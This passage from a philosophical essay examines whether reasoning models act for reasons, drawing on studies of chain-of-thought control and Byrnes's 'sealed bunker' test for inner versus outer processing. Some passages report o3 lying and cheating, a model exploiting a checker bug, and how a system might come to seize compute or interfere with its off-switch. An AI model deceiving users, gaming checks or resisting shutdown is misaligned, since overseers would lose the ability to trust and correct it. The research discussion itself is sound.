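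Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. An agent learns to produce an output because that output contributes to success over a whole episode, for instance by leading to a situation where more reward is available. AlexNet cannot learn in this way, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. A program that learns to play video games can learn in this way, because some moves earn no points but make later scoring moves possible.

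On this account, a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent. Its predictions during pretraining never affect what it reads next, so it cannot learn to make one prediction for the sake of a later one. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought removes this obstacle, because each token becomes part of the next input and the reward depends on the whole sequence. The partial sums in Hanna and Corrado's experiment clearly have instrumental value, since they earn reward only through the total that follows. GRPO keeps no record of what each token leads to, but Butlin accepts methods of this kind if the final reward adjusts the actions that preceded it. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on his later work, reports a similar conclusion about chatbots, that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning makes them sensitive to instrumental value at the level of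 tokens.

Whether the model counts as an agent depends on how one divides up its response. Butlin denies that systems that learn to play slot machines are generally agents, because nothing they do changes the next situation they face. If a whole response counts as one action, a model answering separate questions is in the same position, since it just receives a prompt, produces an output and gets a reward. It qualifies as an agent only if the tokens are the actions. Dividing the response into tokens seems right, because the model reads what it has already written before it continues, for example when it uses its partial sums to work out a total. But then the case for calling it an agent depends entirely on what it does within its own reasoning.

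Butlin also thinks that a trained system remains an agent after its engineers stop the training, since the learning still explains its outputs. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about frozen policies because they asked whether the policy could adapt. DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning, and they too became strong reasoners. Butlin argues that a system which learns by imitation to copy an agent is not an agent itself, because its own learning was not sensitive to instrumental value. By his standard, R1 acts when it checks a factorization, but a smaller model doing the same check would not, even if it responded identically to R1 on every prompt.

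This result is strange if the question is what a system will do next. Finding out whether a model will stop checking when checks no longer matter requires changing the consequences and watching what it does, whatever its history. Butlin does not claim otherwise. He says his account of goals is not about having a goal in mind or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. The pupil who learned to check to get good marks, and still checks after the teacher stops caring, has a goal in his sense.

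Goal-directed action, as defined at the outset, requires that a system do something because of what it tends to bring about, and that it would do something else if those effects changed. Reasoning tokens trained by reinforcement learning meet the first condition, because their past effects explain their present probability. They meet the second only while training continues, when a new reward would change which tokens the model tends to produce. Once training ends, meeting the second condition depends on whether the model adapts to the text in its context.

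*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities that systems have to different degrees, rather than a single threshold. These capacities include planning, learning and autonomy. Goal-directedness is the capacity to direct internal resources, including energy and "cogitation", at a goal. A reasoning model that uses 20,000 tokens on a hard problem and 200 on an easy one has some of this capacity, even though it doesn't move anything. Its autonomy is limited, since people still set most goals for AI systems and leave them to find the plans and sub-goals, such as looking for a difference of squares.

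### Acting for reasons

Butlin's minimal agents include simple game-playing programs, which few people would say have reasons for their moves. In other work he sets the further condition that a system use a model of its environment to search forward and compare the outcomes of different actions before taking one. Such a system is capable of something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

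The algorithms that trained R1-Zero include no such search. They reward whole responses and don't require the model to predict the results of its tokens. But the model may carry out a search in the text it writes. Asked to factor 8,633, it might write that trial division could take up to 24 steps, that looking for a difference of squares sometimes takes only one or two, and that squares are therefore worth trying first. If it then tries squares because of this comparison, it has chosen a line of thought based on where the alternatives would lead. That comes close to Davidson's account, in which a belief about the means helps to cause the action.

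The model did not need an earlier comparison to decide to write this one, because training had made it likely to compare methods at such a point. A chain of thought can therefore contain some actions done for reasons and many more done from habit, and Ryle's regress gives reason to expect the same of any thinker. The comparison may instead be a justification that the model has learned to write before doing what it would have done anyway. A model that relied on the comparison would write the same words as one that did not, but if someone altered the comparison to favour trial division, only the model that relied on it would change its method.

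## What experiments show about how reasoning models steer themselves

Researchers test whether a model relies on the comparisons and checks it writes by changing its training, editing its reasoning partway through, or examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Most experiments have used downloadable models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

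### Habits a model needs before training

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which habits a model already has when reinforcement learning begins. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at this at first. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

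Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' writing: verification, backtracking (dropping a failing approach), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the target back to the given numbers). Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

The experimenters then gave Llama examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, and it matched or overtook Qwen. The examples worked equally well when their final answers were wrong. Filler text of the same length did not help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. Llama had therefore lacked a way to direct its search, rather than correct solutions or extra room to write.

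When Llama's examples contained all four behaviours, training made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. But each of the latter two persisted when the examples paired it with only backtracking. Whether a behaviour lasted therefore depended on which other behaviours the model could use to solve the problem.

Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing out checks such as "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" and simply tried combinations until one worked. Many other studies find checks by looking for words like "wait" and "verify", so they may miss checks that a model makes without using those words.

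### Learning when to take a step

Since examples alone helped Llama so much, pretrained models may already be able to reason, and reinforcement learning may teach them when to use each reasoning skill. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

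The experimenters first used the reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that leads it to write that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the experimenters use the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step is due, and push the base model's activations in the matching direction.

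In the four pairs whose reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy on three mathematics tests, although the experimenters steered only 5–12% of the tokens. In the largest of these pairs, the base model solved 69.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The choice of step and its timing both mattered. In the two pairs that Venhoff and colleagues examined more closely, picking the kind of step at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%. Steering at random positions cut it to 28% in the larger pair and made the smaller hybrid slightly worse than its base model.

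Hybrids did much worse when the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. Venhoff and colleagues report a recovery of 11%, but that figure seems to include a model trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. The four models trained only by imitation average 8.5%. The researchers suggest that imitation teaches a model new kinds of steps, while reinforcement learning teaches it to organize the ones it already has.

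If they are right, reinforcement learning mostly adds cognitive agency. But the paper's title overstates the result. The experimenters trained their directions to make the base model reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so some of the know-how may have come from that training. On the two harder tests, the hybrids in the two larger pairs also recovered only 49–60% of the gap.

### Choosing a method that suits the problem

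The solver of 8,633 switched to squares when trial division looked slow. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for similar choices in 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some on/off variables and the results of several trials, and the model must find the two variables that determine the output under a given rule, such as AND. It can test one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. Testing pairs leaves less to keep track of, but it becomes laborious as the puzzle grows, since 3 variables make only 3 pairs and 16 make 120.

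DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking mostly tested pairs in the smallest puzzles and moved towards elimination in larger ones. Their strategy also depended on the rule. Under AND, an output of 1 rules out every variable that was off in that trial. Under XOR, the output is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is on, so a trial can rule out pairs but never a single variable, and the list of remaining pairs is harder to manage. In XOR puzzles, Qwen almost always kept testing pairs, and DeepSeek turned to elimination less often than under other rules.

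Hu and colleagues conclude that models can limit their effort without having been explicitly rewarded for doing so. However, the number of variables and trials accounts for only a small part of the variation in which method the models choose. The ordinary chat versions of both models made the same switch, so training in long reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The models may have learned from human text to use elimination on long lists.

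### Changing course

In a sample of more than a million responses, reasoning models seldom rescued a failing attempt by changing strategy, although the DeepSeek example, in which R1-Zero writes "wait" and goes back to the original equation, suggests that they do. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle. They had GPT-4o mark the responses that abandoned one strategy for another, which were about 6.3% of the total. Among the smallest model's answers to mathematics problems, 14% of those with a change of strategy were right, compared with 33% of the rest.

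A model that is struggling with a problem is more likely both to change course and to end up wrong, so this difference doesn't show that changing course does harm. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the difference shrank from 18 percentage points to 8, so hard problems explain much of it. Some attempts at a problem also go worse than others, which could explain some of the rest.

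In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changes course mainly when it is unsure. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, to predict which of four options R1 would eventually choose in a multiple-choice test. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave R1's final choice a probability of at least 90% throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others.

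It is less clear whether the reconsiderations or the shifts in what the probe detected come first. On this test, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift. In GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, they tended to come before one, which would fit a model that changes its answer by writing. These patterns also varied with the number of steps that Boppana and colleagues allowed between the two events.

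Changing course when unsure is reasonable, but models also miss chances to do it. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried their smallest model again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. With the added sentence, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The sentence helped more on problems where the model's token probabilities had shown greater uncertainty. On crosswords, it raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

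### Checking answers that are already right

To control its checking well, a model needs some indication of whether its current answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, showed that a model's activations contain this information. They found each point in a response where the model reached an answer, used another model to compare that answer with the known solution, and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer was correct.

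One of their models had 8 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating R1. When the probe scored a right answer and a wrong one from this model's work on mathematics problems, it gave the right one the higher score 84% of the time. Its scores were also well calibrated, meaning about 80% of the answers it scored at 80% were right. A probe for the ordinary chat version of the same model did much worse. However, probes trained on mathematics worked poorly on logic puzzles, so they may detect something narrower than general correctness.

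Models seem to use this information poorly. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most reflection after a model's first answer confirms that answer, and that usually fewer than 2% of reflections correct a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though a check is less likely to find a mistake on an easy problem.

In the earlier example, the solver lost 0.05 points for making a check, so a check with a 2% chance of correcting the answer would be worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 points. But if the reward depends only on correct answers, nothing is deducted for extra tokens, and the same check is worth making.

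Training can also strengthen checks that contribute nothing to the answer. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In each response, they found the first sentence by which a program could extract the correct answer. During training, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that sentence.

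Wei and colleagues attribute redundant checks to the algorithm's practice of giving every token in a right response equal credit, including tokens that come after the answer. Early in training, right responses already repeated their answers slightly more often than wrong responses to the same question, which could start a feedback loop. To break the loop, they cut right responses short soon after the answer and changed the algorithm to favor the shortened versions. The trained models reasoned more briefly and did about as well.

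These checks may be less wasteful than they seem, because the program that located the first correct answer had the solution and the model did not. Checking a sum that turns out to be right isn't necessarily a waste of time, since the sum could have been wrong. To show that a check was wasteful for the model, researchers need evidence that the model's activations had already indicated the result.

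### Stopping early

Two studies provided such evidence by using probes to determine when to stop the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues stopped it when the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold, and then used that answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped it when the probe gave one option a high enough probability.

| Model and test | Threshold for stopping | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
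|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter imitator of R1, mathematics | 0.85 | 24% | 99.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter imitator of R1, mathematics | 0.90 | 19% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux (mostly factual recall) | 0.95 | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.80 | 50% | 97% |

When Zhang and colleagues instead stopped the model after a fixed number of answers, its accuracy was up to 5 percentage points lower for the same number of tokens, so the savings did not come simply from using less text.

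A controller can also work without estimating whether the answer is right. In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks with many turns, such as shopping on a simulated website. They used a rule that tracks how uncertain the model is about its next token. Once that uncertainty stops changing much, the rule forces the model to stop reasoning and act. They report more stable training and higher success rates.

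Such simple rules can improve a model's thinking, but the probes are only weak evidence that the model has little control over it, because they mainly reduced the number of tokens used. R1's training had rewarded correct answers but not short ones, so R1 and its imitators were not failing by that standard when they kept going. The controller added another goal, saving tokens. The instruction to reconsider is stronger evidence of poor control because it raised accuracy, which the training had rewarded. In those cases, the model had stopped when more thinking would have improved its answer.

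When a controller such as a probe ends the reasoning, it uses information from the model's activations, but the model does not make the decision. The cognitive agency then belongs to the model and the controller together, much as Kenton and colleagues attribute agency to a thermostat combined with the process that created it.

### Which sentences change the answer

Removing a written decision from a model's reasoning shows whether it affects the final answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They compared the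 final answers from the two sets, counting continuations from before the sentence only if the model had replaced it with one of a different meaning.

Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where it backtracked, changed the final answers most, and calculations changed them less. Under an older method, which interrupts the model after a sentence and makes it answer immediately, calculations instead appear most important.

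Both results make sense. Suppose a model is factoring 8,633 by dividing by primes, then writes "try squares instead" and "93² − 8,633 = 16". If it has to answer before the subtraction, it lacks a number it needs. But if someone deletes the subtraction and lets the model continue, it will probably do the subtraction again, because the plan to try squares is still in the text. If someone deletes the plan, the model might go on dividing by primes.

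In a chain of thought, deciding on a method therefore has measurably more influence on where the reasoning ends up than carrying it out does. Bogdan and colleagues also found that certain parts of the network keep attending to plans, doubts and checks throughout the rest of the response, while giving little attention to calculations. The sample is small, though, and consists of problems whose outcome was uncertain, where a change of plan can make the most difference. The experiment also shows only what a plan causes, not whether the model adopted the plan because of a comparison it had written or would have adopted it anyway.

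### Reasoning that comes after the answer

On easier questions, the written reasoning often contributes little to the final answer. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with forced answers and a monitor, another language model that read R1's reasoning so far and judged whether R1 had settled on an option. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could. On the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together.

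On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed around the point where R1 wrote that Python 3 behaves differently.

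So a chain of thought can omit that the answer is already nearly settled. Boppana and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models left out what had caused their decisions. A sentence such as "let me go through the options" looks like a decision about what to think about, but it may not affect the outcome. Still, a correct prediction of the answer does not prove that the later text could not have changed it. For example, a solver who is 95% sure of a factorization still does a real check when confirming it.

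*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In nearly all the models it covers, the probability of the final answer rose as the model received more of its own reasoning, which should not happen if the answer is fixed at the start. The two results are compatible because an average over many questions will rise even if the reasoning matters for only some of them. Boppana and colleagues found that division between easy and hard questions.

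### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A reasoning model steers itself largely by writing text that it then reads. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examined whether models can also direct activity that never appears in the text. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told the company's Claude models to write out a particular sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched a pattern associated with that word. In every model, the match was closer than when the model was told not to think about aquariums. Even when told not to, most models matched the aquarium pattern more closely than they matched patterns for random words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the network's last layer, so it had practically no effect on the words the model wrote.

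Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive: "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded." This worked about as well as the instruction. Control prompts included the same word without giving the model a reason to think about it. Some only mentioned that the user often thinks about aquariums, and others tied the reward to the user's thoughts instead of the model's. Whether these prompts were worded positively or negatively made little or no difference.

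The incentive prompt comes close to a direct test of sensitivity to consequences, because the promised reward is the model's only reason in the prompt to think about aquariums. The controls make it unlikely that the words "aquariums" and "rewarded" produced the effect by themselves. But a model may interpret the promise as a polite instruction. Varying the size of the reward, or adding a penalty that outweighs it, would help show whether the model is responding to the reward or following an instruction. Lindsey adds that the effect probably involves many of the same mechanisms that models use to talk about a topic when asked.

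The basic result has since held up in a model that takes images as well as text, tested in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). The experimenters had the model describe a picture of one thing while following an instruction either to imagine a second thing or not to think about it. In the later layers, the instruction to imagine produced a closer match than the instruction not to think about it for 95–99% of concepts, compared with 35–59% for unrelated concepts.

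Another of Lindsey's findings did not hold in the image model. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it had not. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also planted the matching pattern in its activations before the reply, which suggests that its answer drew on a trace of what it had been about to say. In the image model, planting the pattern did not reliably change the judgement, which seemed to depend mainly on whether the word fitted the picture.

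Control over internal activity does not require the ability to report on it. Opus 4.1 detected planted patterns only about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model detected them in 0.3% of cases when simply asked, but in 39.9% when the prompt explained how it might detect them. Metzinger, who counts people as controlling a thought only if they know they can stop it, would probably not accept the aquarium result as cognitive agency, but it would qualify under a definition that requires control but not self-knowledge.

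### Difficulty, effort and stakes

Models generally write more when a problem is harder. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two sizes of GPT-OSS six sets of reasoning problems that people had also solved. The models used more tokens on the sets that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89. In arithmetic, they used more tokens on the harder of two kinds of problem, such as sums of three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons.

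GPT-OSS also lets users set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. If the model adapted its reasoning to the effort users wanted, this setting should affect how long it reasons. It made almost no difference in arithmetic and only modest differences elsewhere. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training had already fixed how the model distributes effort among problems. They discuss an earlier study by Vankov and colleagues, who found similar results, along with long reasoning for questions as simple as 2 + 2, and suspected that models had merely learned to be wordy. But wordiness alone doesn't easily explain why the larger GPT-OSS model wrote more for sums that required carrying when they were in digits, but not reliably when they were in words. People's response times show the same pattern.

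Other models respond more to such settings. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), switching OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on GPQA-Diamond increased reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, spending on reasoning rose by about 80%. Higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy. But the user chooses the setting, so a longer response does not show that the model judged more thinking worthwhile.

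A model that adjusts how long it reasons to a problem's difficulty may still not be responding to what the reasoning achieves. It could have learned to reason at length on certain kinds of problems and do so whether or not the length helps. Such a policy resembles the compiled rules that Russell and Wefald recommended, and it works well as long as conditions remain similar to those in training.

Two of these experiments changed what a mental step would achieve without making the task much bigger. Models used elimination less on XOR puzzles, where it was less convenient, and thought about aquariums more when the promised reward made it worthwhile. Both changes are consistent with sensitivity to consequences, but a learned association between XOR and testing pairs would also produce the first, and obedience would produce the second. The evidence about training is firmer. Reinforcement learning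 strengthened backtracking when it helped to solve puzzles, but also strengthened redundant checks that happened to accompany right answers.

A more direct test would keep the question the same and vary only how much checking the answer matters. Researchers could ask a model to factor 8,633 and add a note that a calculator will verify its factors and let it try again if they are wrong, that wrong answers have no penalty, or that a mistake would ruin an expensive experiment. Other notes could mention calculators and penalties unrelated to the task, like Lindsey's control prompts. If the model checks because of what checking achieves, it should multiply 89 by 97 to confirm its answer less often after the first two notes and more often after the third. If it does so equally often in every case, and can explain what each note means, its checking is probably a habit.

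## Where thinking ends and acting on the world begins

Where an action takes effect only partly separates control over thought from control over the world. Deciding to check 89 × 97 affects what the solver thinks next, while pressing a switch affects the room. But people also move things to help themselves think, and much of their thinking is preparation for physical action.

### Moving a piece in order to think

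In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down the screen one at a time, and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes and found that they turned the pieces more than necessary. A piece with four orientations appears in a random one, so players who decided where to put it before touching it would turn it 1.5 times on average, but the players they recorded turned it more often. They occasionally began turning a piece within a tenth of a second, before all of it was on the screen.

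The extra turns save mental effort. A player can turn a piece 90° on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. The estimate comes from a pilot study of only three players, but the gap is large. Turning a piece as it enters the screen also exposes its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when neither the visible part nor its column showed which piece was coming. In interviews, none reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns.

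Players also use the pieces to check their work. In about 1% of drops, they first moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Intermediate players normally dropped pieces from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 after making this check. The column is harder to judge from higher up, so a check is worth more there, and the solver multiplies 89 by 97 for the same reason.

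Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it requires, the number of steps or the chance of a mistake. A pragmatic action mainly brings the agent closer to a physical goal. Moving a piece to the wall and back leaves it in the same column, but the player now knows more. Kirsh and Maglio therefore want theories of planning to describe each state by what the agent knows as well as by how things are arranged.

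They also see a limit to the usual mathematics of information. An economist can calculate what one more price quotation is worth to someone buying a camera without knowing how the buyer thinks. But the value of turning a Tetris piece depends on what the player is computing at that moment, for example whether they are still identifying the piece or already comparing it with a gap.

An outward movement can therefore serve thought alone, at least in the short run, though the player still wants the knowledge in order to place the piece and score. Conversely, when a chess player silently compares two moves, the board stays the same, but the purpose of the comparison is to change it. So we can tell little about an action's purpose from where it first takes effect. A better boundary would depend on which effects explain why the action happened.

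### The sealed bunker

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes drew a boundary of this sort for computer programs. He wanted to know whether a system that only learns to predict data would ever try to manipulate the world. He distinguished the consequences a step in a program has entirely inside the program, such as passing a number to the next step, from those that run through the outside world.

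To tell a program's inner consequences from the rest, he imagines running it in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean, under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Nothing the program did could reach anyone, and nobody looking at the machine could read what it was doing. The inner consequences are those that would still happen there, for the same reasons.

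Byrnes then classifies processing by why its steps happen. Processing is inner ("within-universe", in his terms) if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated outer consequences. Otherwise it is outer, or "4th-wall-breaking", like an actor who addresses the audience. A habit that formed because of its past outer effects counts as anticipation, even without an explicit forecast. Side effects alone don't make processing outer. Every computer warms the room it is in, but the heat makes its processing outer only if the program takes some step because that step warms the room.

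| Case | Processing | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot trained by reinforcement learning | Outer | Byrnes |
| Simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning | Inner | Byrnes |
| Reasoning token that nobody else reads | Inner | Inference from his test |
| Chess program's search | Inner | Inference from his test |
| Chain of thought rewarded by an automatic checker | Inner | Inference from his test |
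| Chain of thought rewarded by a human rater | Outer | Inference from his test |

A real robot moves its arm at random, receives a reward, and later repeats the movement partly because of what the arm did in the room. A simulated robot could learn the same movement, but its arm, room and reward are all parts of the program and would work just as well in the bunker. Byrnes's boundary therefore does not separate thinking from moving, since a simulated robot that stacks simulated blocks all day acts on an environment in the textbook sense, yet all its processing is inner.

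The remaining verdicts come from applying his test to cases he does not discuss. If a model factoring 8,633 writes "try squares instead" where nobody will see it, the words affect only the text that follows, as they would in the bunker. A chess program would also search the same positions in the bunker. But its processing would be outer if it cut a search short because a real clock was running down, or if it had learned which openings unsettle human opponents.

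When a program compares the model's answer with the correct one, that program can run inside the bunker and every reward arrives as before. A human rater outside couldn't read the answer, so they could give no reward. If tokens became more probable because a person liked the answer, the cause was therefore an outer effect, even if the rater never saw the reasoning. If a trained program that imitates human raters gave the scores, the effect would count as inner again, because nobody would be reacting to the new text, even though people had influenced the program earlier. Some designs for AI without goals in the world go further and exclude every training signal that depends on what the outputs cause once someone uses them.

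The bunker test differs from Hanna and Corrado's division between thought actions and environment actions, which depends on whether the grader scores a token. Under the bunker test, an unscored token can be outer if it is there because it leads to an answer that pleases a rater, and a scored token can be inner if a program does the scoring.

Processing can count as inner even when the model is behaving badly. Byrnes uses "the intended program" to mean only the program running without hardware errors, so a model that exploits a bug in the checker's software is still doing inner processing. "Row-hammer" (accessing some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change their contents) is almost always outer, though a company would regard both as cheating.

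The conclusions about training also don't establish what a model will do once people use it. In a later note in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes discusses reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, lied and cheated in use. He raises the possibility that even training in which cheating was impossible could have pushed o3 towards "ruthless consequentialism", which then led to this behaviour.

### Outer aims from inner training

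Byrnes argued in two steps that predictive systems are safe. He first suspected, with low confidence, that training a system to guess data that are already fixed would produce only inner processing. A model guessing the next word of an old text cannot change the word, so considering its effects on the world would not help it. He was much more confident of the second step, that a system with only inner processing would not steal computing power or interfere with its off-switch, except by freak accident.

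A commenter objected to the first step. They argued that training might produce a system that tries to affect the outside world, even if training never selected for those effects, because such a system could be the simplest one that does well at the task.

Byrnes replied that simplicity can explain how training arrived at a system without being the only explanation of what the system does. Suppose a number inside a model has a particular value because that value scores well in training. The number may also have that value because it helps to exploit a fault in a memory chip, and would be different if chips lacked the fault. The second explanation is enough to make the processing outer, even if the first is also true.

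This clarifies the definition but doesn't answer the objection, since simplicity might still lead training to an outer system. Byrnes's better reply is that prediction doesn't require planning in the real world. A robot trained by reinforcement learning often needs that ability to do well, so training has to give it the ability. A predictor without it would predict equally well and would, he thinks, be simpler.

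Byrnes saw a possible answer to this, which was that planning in the real world may come with building predictive models and searching over strategies, rather than being an extra ability. The commenter said this was basically the objection. Byrnes tentatively disagreed with it.

The disagreement is sharper for reasoning models. Byrnes was defending a pure predictor, and he thought general intelligence would probably also need reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to switch from trial division to looking for squares already searches over strategies. If the ability to plan about the world comes with the ability to search over strategies, training on arithmetic would supply much of the ability to plan. The model would still need something more before it used that ability on anything beyond arithmetic.

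Byrnes also gives an example that counts against his own position. Some people take seriously the idea that the world is a computer simulation, and he supposes that a few of them occasionally try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right about the simulation, its operators would see brains do purely inner processing for a long time and then suddenly do some outer processing, which would count as outer even if the attempts failed. These people need no new ability, because they already choose actions for their effects and have only changed their beliefs about what the world contains.

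A predictor could run into the same trouble indirectly if it modelled such a person in enough detail, because it might carry out the person's attempt to break out as part of the model. Byrnes was mildly optimistic that developers could deal with this, as with other manipulative agents that an AI might meet. He also hoped that a predictor would find it harder than a person to begin outer processing by itself, because its task doesn't involve treating its own steps as causes of anything. A reasoning model lacks that protection, since it learns to choose steps based on what they lead to.

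### Whether it matters if the body moves

A more familiar boundary separates mental acts from bodily ones. In *What Is 'Mental Action'?*, Yair Levy argues that this distinction is either illusory or unimportant. He begins by rejecting three definitions of bodily acts. They can't be acts that involve bodily motion, because mental acts involve motion in the brain. They can't be acts that use the limbs, because pulling a face is a bodily act. And they can't be acts that use muscles, because a person who looks at something on a distant rooftop performs a mental act of attention but also contracts the muscles of the eye.

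Yair Levy argues that some mental acts extend beyond the body. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a parity principle, under which a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if it would count as part of their thinking inside the head. They used it to argue that a notebook can hold a person's beliefs. Levy's claim is more modest, since he thinks only acts extend in this way. In his view, someone who works out 233 × 57 on paper performs an act of calculation that includes the writing, but the paper doesn't become part of the person or store their belief that the answer is 13,281.

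Critics of Clark and Chalmers reply that the paper a person writes on merely affects their thinking. A bowling ball's spin acts on the pins through the surface of the lane, but the spinning does not extend into the lane, and likewise the thinking does not extend into the paper. Yair Levy answers with the example of someone planning a drive from Bilbao to San Sebastián on a map. Tracing the start of one route shows the person that it misses a pretty town, so they change the start, which brings other places within reach. The person keeps producing the inputs to their next thought, a loop that the bowling lane lacks, so there is no natural place to divide the planning into inner thoughts and outer movements.

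Loops make the planning hard to divide, but they don't prove that the map is part of the thinking. A conversation between two people has the same kind of loop, and few would conclude that the two share a single act of thought.

His last argument, which doesn't depend on extended acts, is that the distinction would explain little even if someone could define it. Talking to oneself has nearly the same explanation whether or not one's lips move, as does writing with either hand. Strawson's doubts about mental action also apply to calculating on paper, since the digits of a product come to mind unbidden whether or not the solver is holding a pen. Yair Levy argues that if calculating on paper is clearly something the solver does, calculating silently should be too.

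He suggests asking instead whether an act is overt, meaning that an observer could see what the person is doing, or covert. This distinction has problems too. Donald hammers together something that looks like a boat, but his only aim is to make his neighbour jealous, so an observer can watch a bodily act without seeing what the person is doing. Sarah is baking bread while she lies on the sofa with a newspaper, waiting for the dough to rise, and an observer might not see her doing anything. Brain scans could also make some thoughts observable, and then whether an act was covert would depend on the equipment available.

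Whether a step in an AI system's reasoning is visible depends on who is looking and with what tools. A chain of thought may be open to the developer and hidden from the user, and a probe can detect an answer that the text does not yet contain. Visibility matters for supervising the system, but it doesn't determine what a step is for. A person, for example, can scheme or do sums either on paper or in their head.

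### Choosing where the agent ends

The bunker test requires someone to decide in advance what belongs to the program. In one of Byrnes's own cases, a predictor is shown a copy of its own internal activity as part of the next thing it has to predict. If the predictor takes a step because of its likely effect on those future targets, he calls the processing outer. But the copying is part of the set-up and would continue in the bunker. His verdict makes sense only if the program being tested is the predictor alone, without the rest of the training program. For the simulated robot, the program being tested has to include the simulation.

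Reasoning tokens resemble this case, because a model can write them for their effect on its own next input. They are inner if the program includes the network and its growing text, and outer if it includes only the network.

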